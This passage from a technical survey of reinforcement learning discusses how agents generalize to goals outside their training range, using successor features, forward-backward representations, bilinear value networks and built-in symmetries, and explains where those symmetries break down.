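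Borsa and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who likes coffee and food. She knows the city's best café, which serves no food, and its best restaurant, which serves no coffee. For a small penalty, she can explore and find five places that serve both. Her two stored policies are "go to the café" and "go to the restaurant". If she wants coffee and food equally, either policy gives her about 0.71, whereas the best mixed place gives her 1, minus the penalty for exploring. GPI fails here as it does on the line of cells. Both stored policies would still go to the café or the restaurant after exploring, so exploring appears only to lose reward, and GPI never chooses it.

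The network did much better than GPI with the two stored policies and was soon close to optimal. But although the traveller had been assigned only the two pure preferences, training drew z at random from all mixtures of them, so the network had already been trained on the policies for the test mixtures.

In a larger test, an agent used only camera images to move through a three-dimensional room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. In each of the four training tasks, one kind of object was worth 1 and the others nothing. The test tasks included new combinations of these rewards. Some also gave negative rewards for objects the agent had to avoid, which never happened in training. These tasks are the most clearly outside the training range, although training sampled each z at random from around the assigned task, so some values of z were slightly negative.

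All the agents generalized fairly well without further training, and those with successor features did considerably better than those with an ordinary value network. GPI over the four training policies was more reliable than setting z = w. GPI can handle a negative reward to some extent because each stored policy predicts how many hats it will pick up by accident, and the agent can choose actions that keep this number low.

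Adding the policy for the new task to the four stored ones sometimes made the results worse, especially with negative rewards. Borsa and colleagues think errors in the network's estimates are probably the cause. GPI always picks the highest estimate, so a single large overestimate can determine the action. The network generalized better when they drew z from a wider region around the training tasks. Setting z = w then worked almost as well as GPI over the training policies.

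### Limits on the estimated values

Kim, Park and Kim (2022), in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, limit such errors by computing upper and lower bounds on the value of a new task. Their method requires the new task's weights to be a linear combination of the training weights, but the coefficients may be negative.

Suppose the agent has learned to collect apples and, as a separate task, to collect pears. In the new task, each apple is worth 1 and each pear −1. The agent can't earn more than the best apple collector earns from apples alone, which sets the upper limit. The lower limit is the highest value that any stored policy would achieve in the new task. If the network's estimate lies outside these limits, constrained GPI moves it to the nearer limit before choosing an action. Constrained GPI makes this correction while the agent is acting, so no further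 training is needed.

In general, the upper limit is a sum with one term for each training task. Each term is the task's coefficient times the best possible value for that task if the coefficient is positive, or times a lower limit on the worst possible value if it is negative. For pears the worst value is 0, because an agent can leave them alone, and this makes the limit useful.

On the line of cells, the worst values make the upper limit useless. Suppose the agent has trained on goals 0, 1 and 2, with rewards r₀, r₁ and r₂. The reward for goal 3 is then r₀ − 3r₁ + 3r₂. The worst reward for goal 1 is −16, at cell 5, and receiving it forever gives −160, which becomes 480 when multiplied by −3. For staying at cell 3, the upper limit is therefore −13.41 + 480 − 3, or about 464, although no reward on the line is above 0. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that very low minimum rewards weaken the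 method.

The experiments used a grid with two or four classes of object. Training rewarded one class at a time, and the test tasks assigned a reward of 1 or −1 to every class. Constrained GPI did clearly better than GPI with the same networks. The upper limit lowered 43% of the highest estimates with two classes and 47% with four, so the unconstrained networks often gave values that no policy could have achieved. The upper and lower limits together changed 22% of the agent's actions with two classes and 21% with four.

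The method also helped a simulated arm with four goal locations. Training rewarded the arm for being close to one location at a time, but most test tasks also rewarded it for staying away from some locations. The gains were larger on tasks with at least as many locations to avoid as to approach. These tasks are clearly outside the training range, because training never rewarded the arm for moving away from anything.

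The most direct test of new goal positions used a three-dimensional room divided into 11 by 11 cells. The agent started in the centre and received camera images and the goal's coordinates. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In one version, agents trained on goals on the left and were tested on goals on the right. In the other, they trained on goals within two cells of the centre and were tested on goals farther away. The agents had no further training before the test, so the test goals were outside the training range.

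Constrained GPI did better than GPI in both versions, but every method did much worse on the far goals than on those in the other half of the room. Kim and colleagues suggest that the agents overfitted more to the training goals when those goals were all near the centre.

The theory behind the limits doesn't strictly apply to this test. The networks had to learn the features and used only two. Representing rewards at single cells takes one feature per cell, so two features can't represent the rewards for all the training goals, let alone the test goals. The gains show that the limits can be a useful rule of thumb even when the reward isn't linear in the features.

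### Forward-backward representations

An agent can learn which states its policies lead to in enough detail to evaluate almost any reward, without hand-chosen features. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Touati and Ollivier introduced forward-backward representations for this purpose in 2021. Training uses only recorded states, actions and next states, not rewards.

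The method starts from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after action a in state s. The value of a policy for any reward on states is the sum of M(s, a, s′) r(s′) over all s′. A full table of M would be enormous, so the method approximates it with an inner product of two vectors,

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the data and z identifies the policy. The forward network F describes where the policy leads from a state and action, and the backward network B describes the state it might reach. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the agent turns a new reward into a vector by averaging over the data:

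z_r = average of r(s) B(s).

Substituting the approximation into the sum gives the value F(s, a, z) · z_r. During training, the policy for each z learns to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If the agent sets z = z_r, its policy is greedy with respect to its own value for the new reward, and is therefore optimal if the approximation is exact.

Forward-backward representations are closely related to universal successor features. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same network design for F as for the successor features ψ. The main difference is that the agent learns the features B together with the policies.

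On the line of cells, a forward-backward agent could succeed where GPI failed. Six numbers are enough to represent visits to the six cells exactly. If training covers a suitable range of z, the agent learns a policy for reaching cell 3 even though nobody sets cell 3 as a goal. The training data must include steps around cell 3, but those steps can come from an agent that wasn't trying to get there.

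Such a goal appears in the data as a state but was never assigned as a task. If the recordings stop at cell 2, cell 3 has a frequency of zero, so the average z_r for a reward at that cell is zero and every action ties. For a single goal state, *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses the encoded goal, or z = B(g) in the notation here. This always produces a vector, but for a goal outside the data, B is an ordinary network with an unfamiliar input. This method's training range is therefore the set of states in the data, and it has no special means of reaching goals beyond them.

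The number of entries in the vectors also matters. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the reward the agent implicitly pursues, which is the best linear fit to the true reward using the features B. When there are far fewer features than states, this fit spreads a reward at one cell across similar cells.

The same preprint warns that learning from a fixed dataset can cause extrapolation errors on inputs outside the data. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) stresses that the agent needs to observe many transitions to learn M accurately. It proposes exploring where the estimates are most uncertain, which enlarges the training range instead of extrapolating beyond it.

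*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites 2023 results in which forward-backward representations did better across more settings than methods based on successor features. But out-of-combination goals remain difficult. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* compared four methods on such goals, including the forward-backward method. Their average scores ranged from 10 to 34, presumably in per cent, so none came close to solving the tests.

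Some objectives don't fit the framework because they aren't a sum of rewards for individual steps. For example, how evenly an agent explores depends on all its visits together. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends the method to such objectives. It also notes that the earlier versions produced deterministic policies in practice, which are poorly suited to exploration.

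### Bilinear value networks

A value function can also have two parts without any assumption that the reward is linear. In the bilinear value networks of Hong and colleagues,

Q(s, a, g) = f(s, a) · k(s, g).

The vector f(s, a) describes what the action does in the current state, and k(s, g) describes the change that would bring the agent closer to the goal. Two separate networks, trained together, produce these vectors, which usually have 16 numbers each.

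A simplified version of the point agent's task shows why this split makes sense. Suppose an action's value is minus the squared distance that remains after the step:

−|g − s − a|² = 2 a · (g − s) − |a|² − |g − s|².

The negative squared distance −|s + a − g|² is the inner product of (a, |a|², 1), which doesn't involve the goal g, and (2(g − s), −1, −|g − s|²), which doesn't involve the action a. The agent can learn the first vector from any goal and use it for all the others.

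The split helps with out-of-combination cases such as (s_A, a_A, g_B), because f was trained on (s_A, a_A) and k on (s_A, g_B). An out-of-range goal, however, is an unfamiliar input to k. In the example, k would have to extrapolate 2(g − s) and −|g − s|² beyond its training data, which is the same problem that a plain network has.

An older design uses f(s, a) · k(g), so the second network sees only the goal. The invariant critic described earlier also has this form. Hong and colleagues argue that it can't represent complicated tasks using vectors with so few numbers. If there is an obstacle in the way, for example, the best direction to the goal depends on where the agent is. In their tests, including the state in both networks worked better than the older design and better than giving the first network all three inputs.

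Hong and colleagues used their left-to-right and near-to-far splits to test a simulated arm that pushed blocks, slid a puck, or picked up and placed objects. Near goals were within 0.15 of the centre for pushing and within 0.2 for the other two tasks. In a second stage, the bilinear and plain networks trained further on the new goals, with hindsight relabeling turned back on. The bilinear networks reached higher success rates on every task and both splits.

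These scores were measured after fine-tuning on the new goals, so they don't show that an agent with a factored value function can reach far goals, or goals on the other side, without training on them.

The comparison was also meant to start from similar success rates on the training goals. In five of the six cases for which Hong and colleagues list these rates, the difference was at most 9 percentage points. But when the arm slid a puck to goals on the left, the plain network started at 81% and the bilinear one at 48%. The bilinear network still adapted better to sliding on the right, so a better start on the training goals doesn't explain its advantage there.

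If f contained only information about actions, retraining k alone should be enough for new goals. Hong and colleagues tested this by freezing f during the second stage. The agent did better than the plain network, but its success rate levelled off well below that of an agent that retrained both parts. Nothing in the training forces the two parts to separate cleanly; for instance, doubling f and halving k gives exactly the same values.

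The reverse experiment kept k and replaced f to test whether knowledge about goals transfers when the dynamics change. For example, pushing and sliding have the same aim, but the object slides much more easily in the sliding task. Starting again with a new f achieved a higher final success rate than the alternatives in four of six transfers between tasks. The gains were limited, perhaps because k also depends on the dynamics. When an object is close to its goal, the best next move may be to lift it in one task and push it in another.

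## Where the assumed symmetry does not match the task

An agent with a built-in symmetry applies it everywhere, including places where the task doesn't have it. This causes no trouble on an open plane, but walls and the joint limits of robot arms often violate the two conditions for a group-invariant MDP for some states and actions. The agent then repeats a trained behaviour where it doesn't work.

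### Walls and rewards tied to a place

In case (a), the point agent walks from (−0.2, 0.5) to (−0.8, 0.1) by copying a trip it learned in the unit square. Suppose a short wall stands between (−0.5, 0.2) and (−0.5, 0.4). The wall crosses the straight route, so the agent walks into it. The matching trip in the square, from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.8), had no wall, so the agent never learned to go around one. The agent fails to reach any goal outside the square if the wall lies on the straight route to that goal.

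If the wall is instead in the training square, from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.5), the agent learns a detour and repeats it in case (a), where nothing is in the way, so it reaches its goal but takes unnecessary steps.

Making the wall's position part of the input restores the symmetry, because rotating the scene then rotates the wall too. *Beyond Topology* (2025) takes the same approach with legged robots, including the robot's commands, lasting faults and the randomized properties of the environment in the state so that they all transform together. The symmetry is then exact but covers fewer cases, as with the coloured blocks. No rotation turns a trip without a wall into a trip with one, so training on open ground no longer determines what the agent does at a wall.

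A reward can break a symmetry that the physics has. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid in which the agent receives a reward of 1 at its goal and −0.01 on every other step. In one version, crossing certain cells carries a penalty of 0.5. The supplied goal moves when the scene rotates, but these cells stay where they are. Walking around one of them takes at most two extra steps, which lowers the return by about 0.04 at a discount factor of 0.99, including the effect of delaying the final reward. An agent that learned in a part of the grid without such cells would still reach goals behind them elsewhere, but it would cross the cells, losing 0.5 to save about 0.04.

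### Joint limits and singularities

Suppose the base of a robot arm can turn up to 150 degrees to either side of straight ahead. To move its gripper from 50 degrees on the right to 50 degrees on the left, the arm turns 100 degrees anticlockwise. If this movement is rotated by half a turn, it starts at 130 degrees on the left and ends at 130 degrees on the right. Turning 100 degrees anticlockwise would now take the arm through the 60-degree gap behind it, which the joint can't enter, so the arm has to turn 260 degrees clockwise instead. A policy with half-turn symmetry built in still turns anticlockwise and pushes against the stop, so it fails to reach goals on the far side of the gap.

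At a singularity, an arm cannot move its gripper in some direction. For an arm with two half-metre segments and its elbow bent at a right angle, pulling the gripper 1 centimetre towards the base changes the elbow angle by 1.6 degrees. If the elbow is only 10 degrees from straight, the same movement changes it by about 9 degrees. Translating a trip from the middle of the workspace to its edge can therefore require faster joint movements than the motors allow. Rotating a trip about the arm's base avoids this problem because the elbow angles stay the same, but rotating it about the centre of a table does not, because they change.

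In simulations by Chang and colleagues, strictly equivariant agents became unstable or collapsed when an industrial arm had to reach both a position and an orientation. The researchers mention collisions, contact with the floor and singularities as sources of asymmetry but don't test them separately.

### Gravity and screws

Rotating a scene about a vertical axis doesn't change the direction of gravity relative to the scene, but tilting it does. Without friction, a sideways force of 9 newtons accelerates a 1-kilogram load at 9 metres per second squared. The same force directed upwards doesn't lift the load, because gravity pulls it down with 9.8 newtons. An agent that learned to move loads sideways, with symmetry under all three-dimensional rotations built in, would therefore fail to reach goals above the load and overshoot goals below it.

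An engineer can add gravity to the input as a vector that rotates with the scene. This makes the symmetry exact, but in practice the vector always points down, so only transformations that keep it pointing down can map a trained goal to a new one.

An ordinary screw goes in when turned clockwise, and this stays true if the scene rotates. Its mirror image is a left-handed screw, which goes in when turned anticlockwise. Suppose a robot with reflection symmetry built in learns to tighten ordinary screws on the right half of a workbench. On the left half, it would position its screwdriver correctly but turn it anticlockwise, loosening every screw. Replacing the reflection with a half-turn about the centre of the bench fixes this, because a half-turn carries the right half onto the left and keeps the screws right-handed.

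### Tilted cameras

Turning the objects on a table turns the camera image by the same angle only when the camera looks straight down. Suppose instead that the camera looks down at 30 degrees from the horizontal. If we ignore perspective, distances along the table away from the camera appear half as long, while sideways distances keep their length. A goal 10 centimetres to the right of the gripper then appears 10 units to the right, but a goal 10 centimetres behind the gripper appears 5 units above it.

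An agent with quarter-turn symmetry built in, trained only on goals to the right, would treat the second goal as a rotated version of a goal 5 centimetres to the right. It would move 5 centimetres and stop halfway. If the agent can look again and correct itself, it would eventually reach the goal, but a robot that can move only once would miss.

This calculation assumes that the network receives only the goal's position in the image. A full image also shows the sides of objects and the background. Rotating the full image by 90 degrees makes the blocks look stuck to a wall, a view the camera would never record.

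### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, distinguish a symmetry that contradicts the task from one that merely produces impossible inputs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, apply this distinction to individual inputs. Let p(x) be the probability density of the input x, and let f(x) be the correct output. For an input that occurs, so that p(x) > 0, a network's equivariance under h is

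- correct if p(hx) > 0 and f(hx) = h f(x),
- incorrect if p(hx) > 0 and f(hx) ≠ h f(x),
- extrinsic if p(hx) = 0.

A digit classifier might give the same answer when an image is turned upside down. This invariance is correct for 0, incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for 4, which no longer looks like a digit. One task can therefore contain all three kinds. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) still uses these definitions.

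The definitions assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, but out-of-range goals come from a different one. Under the training distribution, the quarter turn in case (a) is extrinsic, because it maps trips inside the unit square to trips that never occurred. If the distribution also includes the test trips, the quarter turn is correct on open ground and incorrect if there is a wall. An engineer therefore can't tell from a perfect score on the training goals whether the symmetry will work at new ones.

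### Lower bounds on the error

An invariant classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label. If the correct labels differ, it does best by choosing the most probable label, and it misclassifies the inputs with other labels. Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove that the sum of these unavoidable errors over all orbits is a lower bound on the classifier's error, which a sufficiently flexible network can reach. For example, if a reflection swaps two inputs that have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 and different labels, the classifier must be wrong at least 30% of the time.

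A policy usually has to be equivariant instead, and its actions are vectors. If its output at x is c, its output at hx must be hc. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so the squared error at hx is

|f(hx) − hc|² = |h⁻¹f(hx) − c|².

The network has to match all the correct outputs, each turned back by h⁻¹, with a single vector c. The best c is the average of these turned-back outputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. The remaining error is their variance, and averaging this variance over the orbits gives the lower bound.

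In the screw example, let 1 stand for a clockwise turn and −1 for an anticlockwise one. The correct output is 1 on both halves of the bench, but reflecting the left half's output onto the right changes it to −1. If training covers both halves equally, the average is 0, so the robot doesn't turn any screws. If training covers only the right half, the robot turns those screws correctly and all the others the wrong way.

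The wall example works similarly. Suppose four rotated copies of a trip are equally common, and one has a wall across it. When all four are rotated to a common direction, the correct first step is (0.1, 0) in the three open copies and (0, 0.1) in the blocked one, where the agent must first step sideways. The agent learns the average, (0.075, 0.025), so it needlessly veers about 18 degrees off course in the open copies and still walks mostly forwards at the wall.

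Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared the classification bound with trained networks. On printed digits, a network invariant under the eight symmetries of a square can't tell 6 from 9, so it should get half of those two digits wrong, which would make its overall accuracy 90%. Its accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. The invariant network recognized 63% of sixes and 76% of nines. The researchers think it exceeded the bound because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts.

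They also trained a simulated robot by imitation on a mixture of two tasks. One was stacking a green triangle on a blue cube, which works the same way in a mirror. The other was sorting, which does not, because the robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. If a share c of the episodes is stacking, a policy with a built-in left-right reflection symmetry should succeed at most 0.5 + 0.5c of the time, because it can only guess the direction when sorting. Over four runs, this policy's success rate closely followed the limit as c changed, while the ordinary network's stayed fairly constant.

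To use the bounds, an engineer must know how the correct outputs vary across each orbit and how often each input occurs. The bounds are therefore of little use for new goals, since an engineer who had this information about them would hardly need a bound.

### Harm without a contradiction

The lower bounds count only incorrect equivariance, but extrinsic equivariance can also do harm by hiding useful information. Wang, Zhu and colleagues give an example with four points in space, where the two classes lie at different heights and a flat plane separates them. Ignoring the difference between up and down effectively flattens the points onto the ground, where they form the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class. No straight line separates these classes, so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four points right. The symmetry doesn't contradict any example, because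 the reflected points never occur in the data.

The same effect appeared in the sorting task when each side of the workspace was given a shade of grey from its own set of five. Mirroring a scene put shades on sides where they never occurred in the task, so the reflection was extrinsic, and the equivariant network could in principle use the shades to work out which side was which. It succeeded in 71.5% of tests, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network, which could tell left from right directly.

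### When an imperfect symmetry helps

Wang, Park and colleagues found that extrinsic equivariance often helps. In one test, a network saw two pictures of three toy ducks and had to say which of eight rotations had turned the first arrangement into the second. The researchers distorted the pictures, for instance by tilting the camera. When the distortion made the symmetry extrinsic, the equivariant network did better than an ordinary one, especially with little training data. Adding rotated pictures to its training data brought the ordinary network almost to the same level, so the benefit doesn't depend on special layers.

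One distortion made the symmetry incorrect by reversing the direction of the correct rotation whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Reversal doesn't affect rotations by 0 or 180 degrees, so an invariant network can get those right, but it can get at most half of the examples of the other six rotations right. Its accuracy is therefore at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, which matches the result. The ordinary network did better under this distortion.

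They then trained a simulated arm to push, pull and pick up objects, using images from a tilted camera. The equivariant agent outperformed every alternative in all five tasks. It did worse as the researchers lowered the camera from 90 degrees (directly above) to 15 degrees, especially below 30. The ordinary agent performed about the same at most angles, and on pushing and pulling it improved as the camera came down, perhaps because it could see the gripper's height better.

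In a final variation, the environment randomly mirrored the image at every step, left to right, top to bottom, both or neither. The equivariant agent barely learned, while the ordinary one still found a useful policy. The averaging argument explains this. The correct movement (a, b) stays the same in all four cases, but the equivariant network's output flips with the image. When the mirroring is undone, the four correct movements become (a, b), (−a, b), (a, −b) and (−a, −b), which average to zero, so the equivariant policy that best imitates them doesn't move horizontally.

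Tangri and colleagues saw a similar benefit in their image-based tasks, where the cameras were slightly skewed. Over three runs per task, the equivariant agents learned faster and reached higher success rates than the plain contrastive ones.

These experiments show that an imperfect symmetry can speed up learning within the training range, but they don't test goals or directions missing from training. With a tilted camera, rotating the image of a training scene doesn't give the image of the rotated scene, so the orbit argument doesn't guarantee good performance in new directions. An agent might still do well there if the camera is nearly overhead and the two images are almost the same.

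It is not yet clear when extrinsic equivariance helps. In the sorting task, the reflection hid the difference between left and right, which the robot needed to do the task. Rotating a tilted image seems to hide much less information. Wang, Zhu and colleagues leave the general question to future work.

### A bound on the value error

A local asymmetry can also cause errors elsewhere, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it. Chang and colleagues derive a bound on these errors by comparing the real task with a symmetric version of it. As before, let x stand for the state and goal together, with rewards R(x, a) and transition probabilities P(x′ | x, a). The averaged task has

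R̄(x, a) = average over h of R(hx, ha)

P̄(x′ | x, a) = average over h of P(hx′ | hx, ha).

This task is group-invariant, so its optimal values Q̄* are invariant too. Two numbers measure how far it differs from the real task at each x and a:

ε_R = |R(x, a) − R̄(x, a)|

ε_P = ½ Σ_x′ |P(x′ | x, a) − P̄(x′ | x, a)|.

The quantity ε_P is the total variation distance between the two tasks, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event.

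1. Apply one Bellman update to the same value function in both tasks, and let V_max be the largest size of any value. The rewards differ by ε_R. The expected next values differ by at most V_max times the sum of |P − P̄|, which is 2ε_P. The results therefore differ by at most ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P.

2. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, V_max is at most R_max / (1 − γ). Let δ be the largest value of ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P over all states, goals and actions.

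3. Let D be the largest difference between Q* and Q̄*. Updating both functions with the real task's Bellman equation shrinks their difference to at most γD. Updating Q̄* with its own equation instead changes the result by at most δ. Since each function is unchanged by its own update, D ≤ γD + δ, and therefore D ≤ δ / (1 − γ).

Suppose the agent moves on a grid with the four quarter turns as its assumed symmetry, and a wall blocks one move. The three rotated copies of this move are free. In the averaged task, the move succeeds with probability 3/4 and leaves the agent where it is with probability 1/4. In the blocked copy, the agent really stays put every time, so

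ε_P = ½ (|0 − 3/4| + |1 − 1/4|) = 3/4.

In the three open copies, the move always succeeds, so ε_P = ½ (|1 − 3/4| + |0 − 1/4|) = 1/4.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of size at most 1, V_max is 10. The rewards don't differ, so δ = 2 × 0.9 × 10 × 3/4 = 13.5, and the bound is 135. But all values lie between −10 and 10, so no two can differ by more than 20. The bound shows how a local error can spread, but it gives no information about how large the error is here.

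### The actual error at one wall

To calculate the error in a simple case, suppose the goal is in the cell just behind the wall, every step gives a reward of −1, and going around takes three steps. In the blocked copy, the detour has a value of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71, and pushing against the wall once before taking the detour has a value of −1 − 0.9 × 2.71 = −3.44. In the averaged task, pushing usually works, so its value is −1 / (1 − 0.9 × 1/4) = −1.29.

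The averaged value, −1.29, is therefore wrong by 2.15 in the blocked copy and by 0.29 in the open copies, where the true value is −1. The smaller error is harmless because moving straight ahead is still the best choice in the open copies. In the blocked copy, however, −1.29 is higher than the detour's −2.71, so an agent that relies on these values pushes against the wall forever and earns −10.

These errors also affect earlier states from which the agent has to pass through this cell, because a state's value depends on what follows. Each step further back multiplies the error by 0.9. Chang and colleagues show this effect on a grid with random slips by comparing the optimal values before and after rotating the goal but not the obstacles. The differences are largest near the obstacles and fade with distance.

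A trained critic doesn't necessarily learn the averaged task, because it weights the four copies by how often they appear in its data. If a share q of the attempts happens at the wall, the value of moving ahead becomes −1 / (1 − 0.9q). Once q exceeds about 0.70, this value falls below −2.71, and the agent takes the detour in all four copies, even though only one has a wall. An agent that gets stuck at the wall and records every attempt could easily reach this share. If training never includes the blocked copy, q is 0, and the agent learns the correct values for the open copies but gets stuck at the wall when tested there.

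### Ties

An equivariant agent can fail even when the task is perfectly symmetric. For example, if a round rock sits halfway between the start and the goal, a deterministic policy with reflection symmetry built in can't turn left or right, so it never gets past the rock.

Lawrence, Xie and Smidt explain the general rule in a section of the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023). If a transformation h leaves an input x unchanged, so that hx = x, then an equivariant function f must satisfy f(x) = f(hx) = h f(x). Its output must therefore be at least as symmetric as its input. For example, if an agent stands in the middle of four identical charging stations, a quarter turn leaves the scene unchanged. An equivariant policy must then keep the agent still, because a quarter turn would change the direction of any movement.

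The problem also affects goals that are almost directly behind the rock. A network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so if it points straight ahead on the line of symmetry, it points nearly straight ahead close to the line. An ordinary network whose output changes gradually also has to switch from left to right somewhere, but it can do so away from the line of symmetry.

### Random choice and added inputs

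An equivariant policy can still get past the rock by turning left or right with equal probability. After one step to the left, the scene is no longer symmetric, and the policy can continue on that side. *Beyond Topology* allows for such policies and notes that their value functions are still invariant.

The random policy needs a distribution with two peaks. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use policies with only one peak, centred on an average action, and the average of left and right is straight ahead. Some of the agents described earlier used only the average action in tests, which removes the randomness. EquiBot's diffusion policy isn't limited to one peak.

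Sometimes a policy shouldn't break a tie between equivalent actions. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If both players choose randomly among the nine, they match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Equivariant policies treat the nine identical levers alike, so training leads both players to choose the tenth lever, which gives them 0.9 every time.

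Another solution is to give the network an extra input that breaks the tie. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, construct sets of such inputs for a given symmetry. For the rock, the set could contain an arrow pointing left and an arrow pointing right. The program picks one at random and keeps it for the whole trip. Reflection now changes the input because it flips the arrow, so the network can steer in the arrow's direction. The network is still equivariant, since mirroring both the scene and the arrow mirrors the action.

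Choosing at random is right only if both routes are equally good. If traffic rules require the robot to pass on the right, the scene looks symmetric only because the network lacks that information. Lawrence, Xie and Smidt note that the gradient of the training error can reveal what kind of input is missing. The engineer should supply the rule, because a randomly chosen direction would send the robot to the wrong side half the time.

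Some inputs break a symmetry even when they weren't designed to. The image border breaks translation symmetry in convolutional networks, and a compass arrow that always points north breaks rotation symmetry. With this arrow as an input, a rotation-equivariant network can learn to avoid a wall that stands in only one place. But rotating a training scene also rotates the arrow, and the arrow points north in every test scene, so the rotation symmetry determines nothing about the agent's behaviour at unseen goals.

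## Learning where a symmetry holds

So far, the engineer has had to decide in advance which symmetry a task has, and an agent given the wrong one walks into walls or loosens screws. Alternatively, the engineer can propose a symmetry and use recorded experience to learn how far it extends, how strictly to enforce it, or where to switch it off. The engineer still has to name the candidate, such as translations or quarter turns. The experience also comes from the training range, which limits what can be learned from it about goals outside that range.

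### Widening a range of translations

Data augmentation uses a symmetry without special layers, by adding transformed copies of the recorded data to the training set. The copies are useful only if the transformation is a symmetry, because otherwise they describe events that could not happen.

Pinneri, Bechtle and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Data Augmentation for Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, check this with a learned model. Their agent has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. The method has three stages:

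1. A network f learns to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a.
2. The program shifts recorded steps by random vectors u. Each component of u comes from a uniform distribution with adjustable limits. The program adjusts the limits to minimize the average of |f(s + u, a) − (s′ + u)|² minus βH, where H is the entropy of the distribution and β is a fixed weight.
3. The program adds shifted copies of the recordings to the data, and a standard offline algorithm trains the policy.

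The squared error is small if the model predicts the shifted next state from the shifted state. The entropy grows as the limits move apart, so the limits widen until the model's predictions no longer match the shifted next states.

In the main test, a simulated point mass moved around an arena. The 100 recorded trajectories started at random positions and all ended at rest in the centre. A policy trained on these recordings scored zero on other goals. A policy trained with the shifted copies did about as well on the test goals as on the training goal.

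The learned limits make physical sense. They widened to the edges of the arena for position and shrank to zero for velocity. A faster point mass moves further in the next step, so raising its recorded velocity without changing its recorded movement gives an impossible step.

Hindsight relabeling alone could not supply the missing goals. A goal in this task is a place where the point mass comes to rest, and in the recordings it comes to rest only at the centre. Relabeling can turn an earlier state in the trajectory into a goal, but the point mass is still moving there, so the new example doesn't teach the policy to stop. Shifting the whole trajectory also shifts the stopping point, which provides examples of stopping away from the centre.

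The second test used a two-link arm that moves in a plane without gravity. Its state consists of joint angles and their velocities. Adding a constant to the shoulder angle rotates the whole arm about its base without affecting the physics, but changing the angle between the links does affect it. The method widened the limits only for the shoulder angle, so it found a rotation symmetry by trying shifts. Performance on the test goals again rose to about the level on the training goals.

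Pinneri and colleagues then added noise to all the training data from the right half of the point mass's arena. No model can predict random noise, so errors there are large even without a shift. For this test, they therefore compared the error on shifted steps with the error on the original ones. The limits on the shifts moved closer together if the shifted error was larger by more than a set margin, and farther apart otherwise. Shifting a step from the quiet half into the noisy half raises the error, so the method strongly restricted horizontal shifts. The experiment measured only the limits, not policy performance.

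The restriction also removes useful copies. The same limits apply to every recorded step, so the program can no longer shift a trip sideways even within the quiet half. If the wall were short, few shifted steps would cross it and it would add little to the average error, so the limits might instead stay wide enough to allow trips through the wall.

### Matching rotated situations

A network trained on rotated copies may still treat a situation and its copy differently. Mavalankar (2020), in *Goal-Conditioned Batch Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Invariant Locomotion*, added a training objective that discourages this. Three simulated robots first learned to walk straight ahead, then had to learn to walk to goals in any direction. To make a rotated copy of each recorded walk, the program turned the robot by a random angle at the start and replayed the same joint commands in the simulator.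 This works because joint commands don't change when the whole robot turns.

An encoder E turns each pair of state and goal into a vector, and a second network turns the vector into an action. For a rotation h, training minimizes a weighted sum of two errors. One is |E(s, g) − E(hs, hg)|², the squared distance between the vectors for a pair and its rotated copy. The other is the squared error of the action predicted from the average of the two vectors. The first error would be zero if the encoder gave every pair the same vector. The second error prevents this because different pairs require different actions.

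The table shows the average closest distance to the goal, so lower numbers are better.

| Training in Mavalankar | Humanoid | Minitaur | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded walks only | 2.777 | 1.403 | 2.155 |
| With rotated copies | 1.936 | 1.212 | 1.721 |
| With rotated copies and matching | 1.779 | 0.904 | 1.105 |

Compared with rotated copies alone, matching reduced the distance by 36% for the four-legged Ant but only 8% for the Humanoid. The standard deviations were large, between about 0.4 and 1.1. The measure can also overstate success, because a robot that walks straight past its goal gets a good score.

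Mavalankar knew the symmetry in advance and applied it at every angle. Describing the scene in the robot's own frame would have made the two inputs identical without any training. Matching is more useful when the engineer can generate equivalent situations but has no formula for converting them to a common frame.

Augmentation can also improve behaviour on goals the agent has already practised. In *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024), a legged robot trained without augmentation usually learned to climb in only one direction, always with the same leg first. It turned around twice when it could have climbed backwards. With augmentation, it started with whichever leg was closest to the object.

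### Relaxed networks

Augmentation allows a network to depart from the symmetry, while equivariant layers prevent this. Relaxed networks can also depart from it, but they incur a penalty for doing so.

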